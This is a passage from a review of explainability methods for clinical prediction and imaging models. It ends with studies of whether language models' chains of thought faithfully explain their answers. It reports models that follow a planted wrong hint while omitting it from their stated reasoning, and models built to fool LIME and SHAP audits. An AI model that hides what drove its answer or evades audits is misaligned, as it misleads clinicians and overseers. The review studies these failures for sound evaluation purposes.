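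Brown and colleagues rescaled the integrated gradients scores to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. This makes large scores easy to spot, but the scores no longer add up to the rise in risk. A clinician can see that the oxygen reading stood out, but not how many percentage points it contributed. Each score also covers a single reading, so a steady rise in heart rate appears as several separate scores instead of a trend.

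### Patients who could not exist

All these methods, apart from some counterfactuals, run the model on made-up patient records. If LIME alters each input independently, it can produce a record in which systolic blood pressure is lower than diastolic, which is impossible. SHAP can do the same by combining one patient's systolic pressure with another's diastolic. Training does not ensure that the model's outputs for such records are sensible, yet the explanation depends partly on them.

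In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) altered the records of criminal defendants as LIME does, then plotted the real and altered records together using principal component analysis. The altered records were spread out very differently from the real ones.

One fix is to use real patients instead. Di Martino and Delmastro describe DLIME, which groups the training records into clusters and fits the simple model to the cluster closest to the patient. However, a patient with an unusual combination of conditions may have few close neighbours, in which case the simple model is fitted to patients who are not very similar.

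### Inputs that rise and fall together

Correlated inputs create a choice that no algorithm can settle. Suppose creatinine always rises and falls with urea, and a model reads only urea, which raises a patient's risk from 10% to 30%. To calculate v(S), developers need values for the inputs outside S, and they can fill them in differently:

| Inputs outside S | v(urea) | v(creatinine) | Urea's share | Creatinine's share |
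|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to reference values | 30% | 10% | 20 | 0 |
| Filled in from patients who match on S | 30% | 30% | 10 | 10 |

When the explanation uses matching patients, creatinine alone is enough to predict the higher risk, because everyone with that creatinine level also has high urea. Creatinine therefore gets half the credit, although the model never uses it. Reference values give a correct account of what the model computes, but developers must run the model on a patient with high creatinine and normal urea, and the data contain no such patient.

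An auditor needs the version of SHAP with reference values to find out whether a model uses an input it should not, such as ethnicity. A researcher looking for measurements that carry information about a disease may prefer the version with matching patients. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* notes that faithfulness varies considerably with such choices, and that some versions can produce explanations that contradict medical knowledge. Papers that report only "SHAP values" do not specify which version they used.

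### How closely LIME fits

LIME draws its artificial records at random, so a second run can give a different explanation for the same patient. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, lists this among the method's limitations. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* suggests that this variation may partly explain why anaesthesia researchers use SHAP more. Drawing more records reduces the variation but takes longer. Fixing the random seed makes the explanation repeatable but no more faithful to the model.

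*Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) measured how well LIME's simple model matched a random forest's predictions on four public health datasets, and how much LIME and SHAP agreed on the most important inputs.

| Dataset | Average gap between LIME's risk and the forest's | Same yes-or-no prediction | Rank correlation of LIME and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 11 points | 93% | 0.46 |
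| Diabetic retinopathy | 17 points | 54% | 0.08 |
| Breast cancer | 12 points | 98% | 0.16 |
| Early diabetes | 21 points | 92% | 0.66 |

The explanations are rough, since their risk estimates differed from the model's own by 11 to 21 percentage points on average. For retinopathy, LIME's model reached the same yes-or-no prediction as the forest barely more than half the time. The average gap in risk was largest for early diabetes, where LIME and SHAP agreed best, so agreement between two methods is a poor guide to how well either fits the model.

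SHAP reproduced the forest's risk exactly on all four datasets, but Qureshi and colleagues caution that this follows from how TreeSHAP works and does not show that SHAP is better than LIME. The exact match is also weak evidence that the shares are right, because different shares can have the same total. In the ward example, the shares of 17.5 and 12.5 sum to 30, but 29 and 1 would too.

The length and coverage of the anchors varied with the dataset. At a target precision of 95%, rules for breast cancer needed about two conditions and covered 22% of patients, while rules for retinopathy needed about 14 and covered 1%. A rule that long and narrow is not much easier to use than the patient's record. The rules were also unstable. After the researchers added a little random noise to the breast cancer records, the old and new rules shared on average less than a third of their inputs. However, the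 researchers did not account for the normal range of each measurement when adding noise, so it may not resemble the variation between two real blood tests.

### Different answers for the same patient

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance. Of these, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared whether the methods picked the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same sign, but not about the exact numbers, which they considered impossible to compare.

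The researchers then compared six methods on several kinds of non-medical data. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with 20 inputs. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know which method to choose.

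Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a record. Integrated gradients agreed well with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input's value. Agreement between the two pairs was poor. A logistic regression shows why this could happen. If the weight on lactate is 0.5, the gradient of the log-odds is 0.5 for every patient. Integrated gradients multiplies 0.5 by the difference between the patient's lactate and a reference value, which gives zero for a patient whose lactate equals the reference. Both numbers are correct, because an increase in lactate would raise this patient's risk, but their current lactate does not raise it relative to the reference.

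This defence does not cover all disagreements. If two methods estimate Shapley values against the same reference patients and their results differ, at least one is wrong. A doctor who sees only one list of top inputs also cannot know that another method would have produced a different list.

Studies of patient data have found the same problem. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) compared explanations of models for two Australian hospitals in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*. They explained boosted trees with SHAP, and a neural network with both SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which traces a prediction back through the network's layers. They retrained each model five times.

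| Explanations agree on | Deterioration on the ward | Readmission of children |
|---|---|---|
| The top input | 84% | 55% |
| The top two, in any order | 20% | less than 1% |
| The top three | less than 3% | not reported |

These figures combine differences between methods with differences between models, which may have learned to use different inputs. They are still relevant to a hospital that retrains its model every year, because the reasons shown for a patient's score may change even if the patient's condition does not. Vital signs also affect one another, so several of them may be almost equally good candidates for the second most important input.

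*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared the rankings from SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, and the highest correlation between any two was 0.11. Permutation importance measures accuracy across all patients, so its ranking need not match the others. Explanations may also be less consistent when the outcome is rare. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* cites a test on British lung-cancer records in which SHAP and LIME became significantly less consistent as cases became rarer in the data.

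*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. The resulting model may behave more simply across records similar to a given patient's, making it easier to describe. But developers would still have to test the explanations for faithfulness, since two methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

### Models built to mislead

Slack and colleagues also showed that a developer can exploit the difference between real records and the artificial ones LIME and SHAP generate to build a model that discriminates by race or sex but gets harmless-looking explanations from both methods. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. Because such a model still discriminates on real records, a hospital can detect the discrimination without explanations by comparing the model's predictions for real patients from different groups, a check that a vendor's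 explanation cannot replace.

### Deletion tests on hospital records

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, ran the deletion tests described earlier on records from MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database. They trained three neural networks on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each of the nine combinations of network and task, they scored the explanation methods on about 1,000 samples by multiplying comprehensiveness by (1 − sufficiency), and compared them with a method that picked inputs at random.

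| Method | Beat random choice | Beat LIME | Beat SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | – |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | – | 2 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

In three of the nine combinations, randomly chosen inputs scored better than those LIME chose. LIME had only 200 artificial records per sample, which is few for a long hospital stay with many readings. More might have improved its score, but it was already slow. Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining all 137,778 samples for the task of predicting death would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 with Kernel SHAP. They advise against using either method for deep networks that process records over time. This advice does not extend to TreeSHAP, which works on a different kind of model.

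Gradient-weighted attention combines a network's attention weights with gradients. It beat integrated gradients in four of the six combinations where it could run, and was about 15 times faster. This is evidence that attention can contribute to a faithful explanation, but Fan and colleagues did not test attention weights alone, the subject of Jain and Wallace's criticism.

Deletion produces records unlike any real patient's, so the scores have the same weakness as the methods they rank. The comparison with random choice is stronger evidence because it used the same kind of deletion. For neural networks on hospital records, integrated gradients is therefore better supported than LIME, with SHAP between them.

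### Reasons for a prediction and causes of illness

Brankovic and colleagues stress that attributions, like the contributions in a readable model, are not necessarily causes. They compared the top input for each correctly predicted deterioration with the measurement that later triggered the hospital's alert. In 37% of the boosted trees' explanations, the top input was administrative, such as length of stay, and could not have been the trigger. Those explanations may have been faithful to the model, since a long stay can help predict deterioration, but they would not have told a doctor what to treat.

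This mistake is easiest to make with counterfactuals, because they are worded as changes. Imrie and colleagues explain that a counterfactual is causal for the model, since changing the input does change the output, but not necessarily for the patient. In Brown and colleagues' example, one change that would lower the predicted risk is giving the patient less oxygen. Like stopping prednisone in the readmission model, this would improve the score but could harm the patient.

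## How are image readings explained after training?

An attribution for a patient record is a short list of named measurements. But a chest X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 unnamed inputs, so developers display the attributions as colours over the image. This saliency map, or heat map, shows where the network's output was sensitive to the pixels, but not what the network detected there. Researchers test named concepts or generate altered versions of the image to find that out.

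### Gradients and occlusion

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient. If F is the network's score for a diagnosis and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, then:

saliencyᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ

In a gradient saliency map, a pixel gets a high value if a slight change in its brightness would change the model's score, F, a lot. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* notes that such maps do not distinguish pixels that support the diagnosis from pixels that contradict it. Many displays drop the gradient's sign, but keeping it would not make that distinction either, because a positive gradient means only that a brighter pixel would raise F.

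Gradients can also miss the evidence that mattered most. Suppose a network counts white pixels at the base of the lung as a sign of fluid, but stops counting at 500. If a patient has 2,000 such pixels, changing one of them makes no difference, so the gradient is zero for the pixels that led to the diagnosis. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradients over a series of images that changes gradually from a blank image to the patient's.

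Occlusion tests the network more directly. Developers cover one square of the image with grey, run the network again, record how far the score falls, and repeat with the next square. If the probability of pneumonia drops from 90% to 40% when the square covers the lower left lung, that area gets a value of 50 percentage points. *An Explainable AI Paradigm for Alzheimer's Diagnosis Using Deep Transfer Learning* describes gradient maps as an analytical form of occlusion, although a gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, while occlusion measures the effect of a large one.

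If the patient has pneumonia in both lungs, covering either one may leave the probability at 90%, and the map will show nothing in either place. LIME hides many random combinations of regions when applied to images, so some of its altered copies cover both areas. Like deletion tests, both methods run the network on unrealistic inputs.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) starts from the network's last layers instead of the pixels. These layers hold a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each location. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used DenseNet-121, a network that turns a 320-pixel X-ray into 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells.

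Let Aₖ be feature map k. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight and adds up the weighted maps:

αₖ = average of ∂F/∂Aₖ over all cells

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

The weight αₖ is positive if more of pattern k would raise the score for the diagnosis, and negative if it would lower it. An invented network with two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, and weights of 0.5 and −0.25, gives this result:

| Location | First map (0.5) | Second map (−0.25) | Weighted sum | Heat map |
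|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 − 0 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | 0 − 1.0 = −1.0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 2 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0 |

In the bottom left, the evidence counted against the diagnosis, but Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. In the bottom right, evidence for and against the diagnosis cancelled out. Both corners therefore look the same on the heatmap as areas with no evidence either way.

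Chapagai and colleagues point out that some networks, including DenseNet-121, average each feature map and then take a weighted sum of the averages. In such a network, the map adds up to the score, apart from a constant, before its negative values are set to zero. In the example, the total is 2.0 + 0.5 − 1.0 + 0 = 1.5 before zeroing, and the heat map adds up to 2.5 after it. The map therefore spreads the score over the image and provides no independent evidence that the score is right.

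Developers usually rescale each map so that its highest value is 1, so a weak prediction and a confident one can have equally bright spots. The spots are also coarse, because each cell in DenseNet-121's grid covers 32 by 32 pixels of the X-ray. Stretching the grid over the image makes them look smooth. A variant, Grad-CAM++, weights each cell separately, which helps when there are several small abnormalities.

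The reader of a heat map has to infer why an area is highlighted. If the map highlights the edge of a mole, a dermatologist will probably assume the network responded to an irregular border, but it may have responded to a hair, a ruler or the colour of the surrounding skin. Highlighting an area also cannot show that the network responded to a property of the whole image, such as blur.

### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

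*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a saliency method can help explain a trained network. One test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, working from the output layer down to the input. If the map hardly changes, it does not depend on what the network learned. The other test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned no real link between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

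The researchers ran these tests on networks for everyday photographs, clothing and handwritten digits. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers had random weights. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by Grad-CAM's. Both methods produced maps resembling the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs neither training data nor a network. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for "bird", even though these methods would draw the same outline for a network with random weights.

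With random weights, the signs of the integrated gradients attributions became unrelated to the originals, but the bird was still visible. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the change in the pixel, so the picture itself appears in the map. A person judging the map by eye could easily accept it as an explanation of the untrained network.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) repeated the random-weights test on chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumonia and pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. A method passed if its maps from before and after the weights were randomised were less alike than the maps of two different patients.

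| Method | Adebayo and colleagues | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| XRAI | Not tested | Fail | Fail |

Only Grad-CAM passed every test. The results for guided backpropagation may conflict partly because the tests used different pass marks and different images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reformulated test, using pictures with several or partial objects, that guided backpropagation also passes. Failure on one set of images is therefore a reason to be cautious about a method but not enough to rule it out. A pass is also limited evidence, because a map can depend on the weights and still describe them wrongly.

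### How well do the maps mark the disease?

Arun and colleagues also measured how well eight methods marked the abnormal area. They treated each pixel's brightness on the map as a prediction that the pixel was abnormal, and scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. They compared the methods with a network trained specifically to outline the abnormality and with a fixed "average mask" showing where radiologists had marked abnormalities in earlier patients.

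| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients by adding whole regions of the image at a time, was the only method significantly better than the average mask, which ignores the patient's X-ray. Its maps were therefore the most plausible of the eight. But XRAI had failed the random-weights test on both diseases, which is a reason to doubt that its maps described how the network worked.

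XRAI was also the most repeatable method. Its maps from two separately trained copies of the pneumonia network had a similarity of 0.836, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.270 for SmoothGrad. This is only limited evidence in XRAI's favor, because a method that depends little on the weights will give similar maps for both copies. Two networks may also reach the same diagnosis from different parts of the image, in which case faithful maps should differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the maps need not agree.

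*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger comparison that used radiologists as the standard. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on X-rays from Stanford, and the researchers compared seven saliency methods with these outlines. A separate group of radiologists outlined the findings again to show how well people agree. To give the methods a fair chance, the researchers combined 30 networks into one model and counted only images in which the model had correctly detected the finding.

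Two measures were used to compare the maps with the radiologists' outlines. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area inside both the map's outline and the radiologists' outline, divided by the total area inside either. The hit rate is the share of images in which the map's brightest point lies inside the radiologists' outline. The two measures can give conflicting results. In one image of fluid around the lung, the IoU was only 0.078, but the brightest point was inside the radiologists' outline.

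Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its average IoU was 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2% lower, and it was less accurate on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. On two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), it overlapped with the reference outlines better than the radiologists did. The radiologists had an advantage because they knew which findings were present.

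Image readings are harder to explain when scans have many slices. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps for a network that reads three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) bases its conclusion on an assessment of maps for arm X-rays against four criteria.

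### A missed lesion or a misleading map?

When a map fails to mark the lesion, either the map misrepresents what the network used or the network relied on something else in the image. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark cannot separate these explanations. It is therefore unclear why Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, only 35.7% of the time, even though the model detected them with an area under the curve of 0.969.

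Arun and colleagues give another example. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead. A faithful map would then highlight the tube and score badly on localisation, because much of the tube lies outside the area radiologists marked. Localisation scores therefore measure a map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested the faithfulness of saliency maps with subtly altered chest X-rays. For a commercial prototype, the alterations lowered the area under the curve by 8.6% without affecting the saliency map, so the map did not show what had changed the model's predictions. This is much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than a poor match with a radiologist's outline.

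In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, Costa da Silva (2026) trained three networks to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using small square images cut from microscope slides. The study compared each map with outlines drawn by pathologists and trained students for 2,847 images containing cancer. To test faithfulness, it replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the image's average colour in 100 steps and recorded the average fall in the predicted probability.

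| Method | IoU with expert outlines | Average fall in probability | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three versions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The overlap figures are for the most accurate network, and the falls in probability are averages over all three networks. SHAP ranked third for agreement with the pathologists but first for faithfulness, so a hospital that chose a method by agreement alone would not have chosen the most faithful one. The other four methods ranked in the same order on both measures. The difference in overlap between SHAP and Grad-CAM++ was not statistically significant, and the study did not test differences in faithfulness for significance.

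Speed matters in pathology because one slide can contain 10,000 to 50,000 such images. Grad-CAM++ would take roughly 10 to 50 minutes per slide, and the averaged version of LIME would take 87 to 440 hours. LIME also worked poorly on images that were entirely tumour. Hiding any one region left plenty of tumour visible, so every region received a low weight.

Networks with a higher area under the curve had maps that agreed better with the experts. The correlation across 15 combinations of network and method was 0.81. Costa da Silva takes this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned medically relevant features. But the 15 combinations include only three networks, all trained on slides from the same two Dutch hospitals, and the overlap scores exclude images that the networks misclassified.

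### Do the maps warn of errors?

Clinicians often rate heat maps favourably, according to Ud Din and colleagues' review, and people often hope that a strange-looking map will reveal a wrong prediction. To test this, Chapagai and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then ran both networks on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions about 12 findings. Between 47% and 66% of the findings reported were false alarms, depending on the network and hospital.

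The researchers measured whether the heat lay in a sensible place:

enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest / share of the image that the chest fills

Enrichment is the share of the heat that falls on the chest, divided by the share of the picture that the chest fills. If 80% of the heat falls on a chest that fills half the picture, the enrichment is 1.6. A value of 1 means the heat is no more concentrated on the chest than elsewhere. For DenseNet-121, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct findings and false alarms. A false alarm usually arises because something in the chest resembles disease, so its heat falls on the chest too.

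The next table gives the area under the curve for separating DenseNet-121's correct findings from its false alarms, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence is how far the network's output was above its threshold for reporting the finding.

| Warning signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment of the Grad-CAM map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| The network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

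The maps were informative only in Hanoi, where they were still less informative than confidence. The researchers then built a detector at NIH that combined enrichment with confidence and with how much the output changed when they mirrored the X-ray. Adding enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi. After accounting for the other two signals, more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany false alarms at NIH but less likely to do so in Hanoi. This is probably mainly because the networks reported a different mix of findings in each place.

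Keeping only the more confident half of DenseNet-121's findings in Hanoi cut the share that were false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment cut it only to 50.3%. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps had passed the random-weights test, so a map can depend on what a network learned and still be poor at identifying its mistakes.

Enrichment is a crude summary, however. A radiologist would look at where the map is bright, and might notice that a map for an enlarged heart highlights a shoulder blade or the top of a lung. Chapagai and colleagues did not test human readers. They recommend monitoring confidence and adjusting the network's thresholds on local patients. Adjusting the thresholds would address a serious failure that the heat maps did not fix. With thresholds set at NIH, DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs there but only 0.8% at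 Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford patients well.

### Testing a named concept

A doctor may want to know whether a network uses irregular borders, wherever they appear in the image. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced a way to test this, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). TCAV works on a finished network and needs only a small collection of examples, whereas a concept bottleneck model needs concept labels during training.

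Suppose the concept is "irregular border". Developers collect some images that show it and some random images, run them all through the network and record the values in one of its inner layers. They fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups by these values. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, v, points from the random images towards those with irregular borders. For each image of a melanoma, they then calculate how the melanoma score F would change if the layer's values moved a little in that direction:

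sensitivity = v · ∇F

Here ∇F is the gradient of F with respect to the layer's values. For a layer with two values, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. This is positive, so more of the concept would raise the melanoma score. The TCAV score is the share of melanoma images with a positive sensitivity, for example 0.8 if 80 out of 100 have one. Even a meaningless direction produces some score, so developers repeat the procedure with different random images and discard concepts whose scores could be due to chance.

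The TCAV paper applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. For the most severe grade, the concepts that a specialist considered relevant scored highly. For the mild grade, a sign typical of more serious disease also scored highly, which was consistent with the network's known tendency to rate mild cases as moderate. A heat map could have shown which areas of the retina the network was sensitive to, but not which of these signs it was responding to.

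TCAV gives a global explanation, but its score treats a sensitivity of 0.001 the same as one of 0.4, so a concept can score 1 and barely affect any prediction. The direction v can also be mislabeled, as a concept score can. For example, if most of the images with irregular borders contain a ruler, v may represent the ruler rather than the borders. Developers can test only the concepts they think of.

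### Generated counterfactual images

A counterfactual for a patient record changes a few numbers, but changing a few pixels rarely produces a believable X-ray. Researchers therefore train a generative model, a network that produces realistic images, and use it to alter the patient's picture until the classifier's output changes. In one common form, the altered image x′ minimises:

[f(x′) − target]² + λ × difference between x and x′

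If the classifier gave the original image a 90% probability of melanoma, the target might be 10%. The second term keeps the new picture close to the original, and the generative model keeps it realistic. A doctor then compares the two pictures and describes what has changed, such as a paler mole or a smoother border. This comparison can show which features the classifier responds to, as well as where they are in the image.

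The generative model may also change features that the classifier ignores. If pale moles in its training images usually have smooth borders, it may smooth a mole's border when it lightens the colour, even if the classifier responds only to colour. Researchers can test this by changing only the colour and running the classifier again.

### The COVID-19 audit

The best-known use of these methods exposed a fault in networks trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many researchers built these networks early in the pandemic and reported excellent accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such networks became less accurate on new datasets, and used these methods to investigate why.

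Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that researchers combined saliency maps, generated images and manual editing to study these models. Some saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the picture. The researchers' computer science school, the Allen School (2021), also reported that the networks relied on the patient's position. Radiographers often X-ray very ill patients in bed, so position can indicate severe illness without being a sign of COVID-19.

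The way researchers assembled the training data made such shortcuts likely. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) used 655 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and 1,069 X-rays, taken before COVID-19 appeared, of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. A network might then recognise which collection an X-ray came from instead of the disease, as with the pneumonia X-rays from different hospitals.

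The evidence of the fault is convincing because several methods identified the same kinds of features, and because editing an image directly tests whether a feature affects the output. A single saliency map would have been weak evidence, particularly one that highlighted the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at other hospitals is not enough, since a shortcut may work there too. If every hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, a network that relies on the patient's position can remain accurate at all of them.

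### The audit of skin-lesion classifiers

In a later audit, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used generated images to examine five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions that look similar. For each classifier, a generative model produced pairs of images, one of which the classifier scored as more likely to be melanoma than the other. Dermatologists then described the differences they considered medically meaningful.

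The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, but they also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance affects every pixel, so a heat map has no particular place to highlight, but the difference is visible in a pair of generated images because one looks pinker than the other.

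The audit shows which features can change a classifier's output, but not how many patients the classifier misdiagnoses because of them. To estimate that, researchers would have to measure the classifier's errors on real photographs with different colour balances. The method also depends on what dermatologists notice and how they describe it.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the COVID-19 audit, the drop in accuracy gave the researchers a reason to look for shortcuts. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues examined a harder case, testing whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to a user who did not know what to look for. They trained networks on images, including X-rays, to which they had added artificial signals, and confirmed that the networks relied on those signals. Some signals were easy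 to see, such as a tag in the picture, and others were not, such as a slight blur.

In tests, feature attributions, concept tests like TCAV, and methods that list the training images with the most influence on a prediction were all ineffective at detecting a shortcut signal the user did not know about, especially when the signal was a blur. Attributions also appeared to show that a network used a signal when it did not. A developer who checks a few heat maps and sees nothing odd therefore has little reason to conclude that the network is free of shortcuts.

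This experiment did not include generated images. They can reveal changes that cover the whole picture, as the skin audit showed, but a person still has to see the change. In Zhang and colleagues' study, experts who tried to identify the altered X-rays were right less than 44.8% of the time. If a classifier relies on a texture that faint, a doctor may see no difference between the original and the counterfactual, even side by side.

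## Do a language model's written reasons explain its answer?

Unlike a heat map, a language model can give reasons for its answer in words. It takes a patient's history, and perhaps a scan, and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. If the user asks for step-by-step reasoning, the model writes this reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the diagnosis.

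The chain of thought becomes part of the model's input, so it may help the model calculate the diagnosis, much as written working helps a person with a long sum. But the input also still contains the whole case. The model may calculate the diagnosis directly from the case, and then the chain only justifies an answer that the model would have given anyway. If a chain mentions a swollen calf and a fast heart rate and ends with "pulmonary embolism", a doctor can't tell from the text which of these happened.

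Written reasoning is therefore hard to place among the three families. It works like an in-model explanation if it helps produce the answer, and like a post-model explanation if it only justifies one. In *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Collaco, Prabha and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine systems that plan and carry out medical tasks in several steps. They classed explanations as intrinsic if the system generated them as part of its reasoning workflow. By that rule, written reasoning can count as intrinsic even if it had no influence on the answer.

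Many developers assume that a language model's written reasons, or chain of thought, explain its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 (40%) had a method or a safety argument that would fail if the chain were not a true account of the model's computation, compared with 21.7% of all the papers.

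### Planting a hint

One way to test whether a chain of thought is faithful is to add something to the question that changes the answer, then check whether the chain mentions it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* tested three commercial models from 2025 this way on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers added a line stating that a wrong option was correct.

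| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct with a wrong hint | 27% | 17% | 15% |
| Chose the option in the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the wrong hint | almost never | 51% | almost never |

In a hospital, the hint might be a referral letter that suggests a diagnosis. If the model adopts that diagnosis but cites only the symptoms in its explanation, the doctor may mistake the answer for an independent second opinion. Mentioning the hint did not stop Claude from following wrong hints about as often as the other two models.

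These results depend on the model and the hint. In older tests that Barez and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked an option because the correct answers in the examples had all been in the same position. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the position. The three 2025 models hardly reacted to the same trick on the medical questions. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of general reasoning models, used hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion. It warns that more explicit wording may make models both follow and mention a hint more often, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

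A chain of thought that omits the hint is incomplete, but it may still have contributed to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the written reasoning. In Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, the chain often had a measurable effect on the answer even when it did not mention the hint. A hint test can therefore show that a chain left out a cause, but not that the causes it does mention are false.

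### Removing the evidence for a step

A second test removes a step and checks whether the answer changes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the model had to quote the words in the question that each step of its reasoning relied on. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time in the question and ran the model again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

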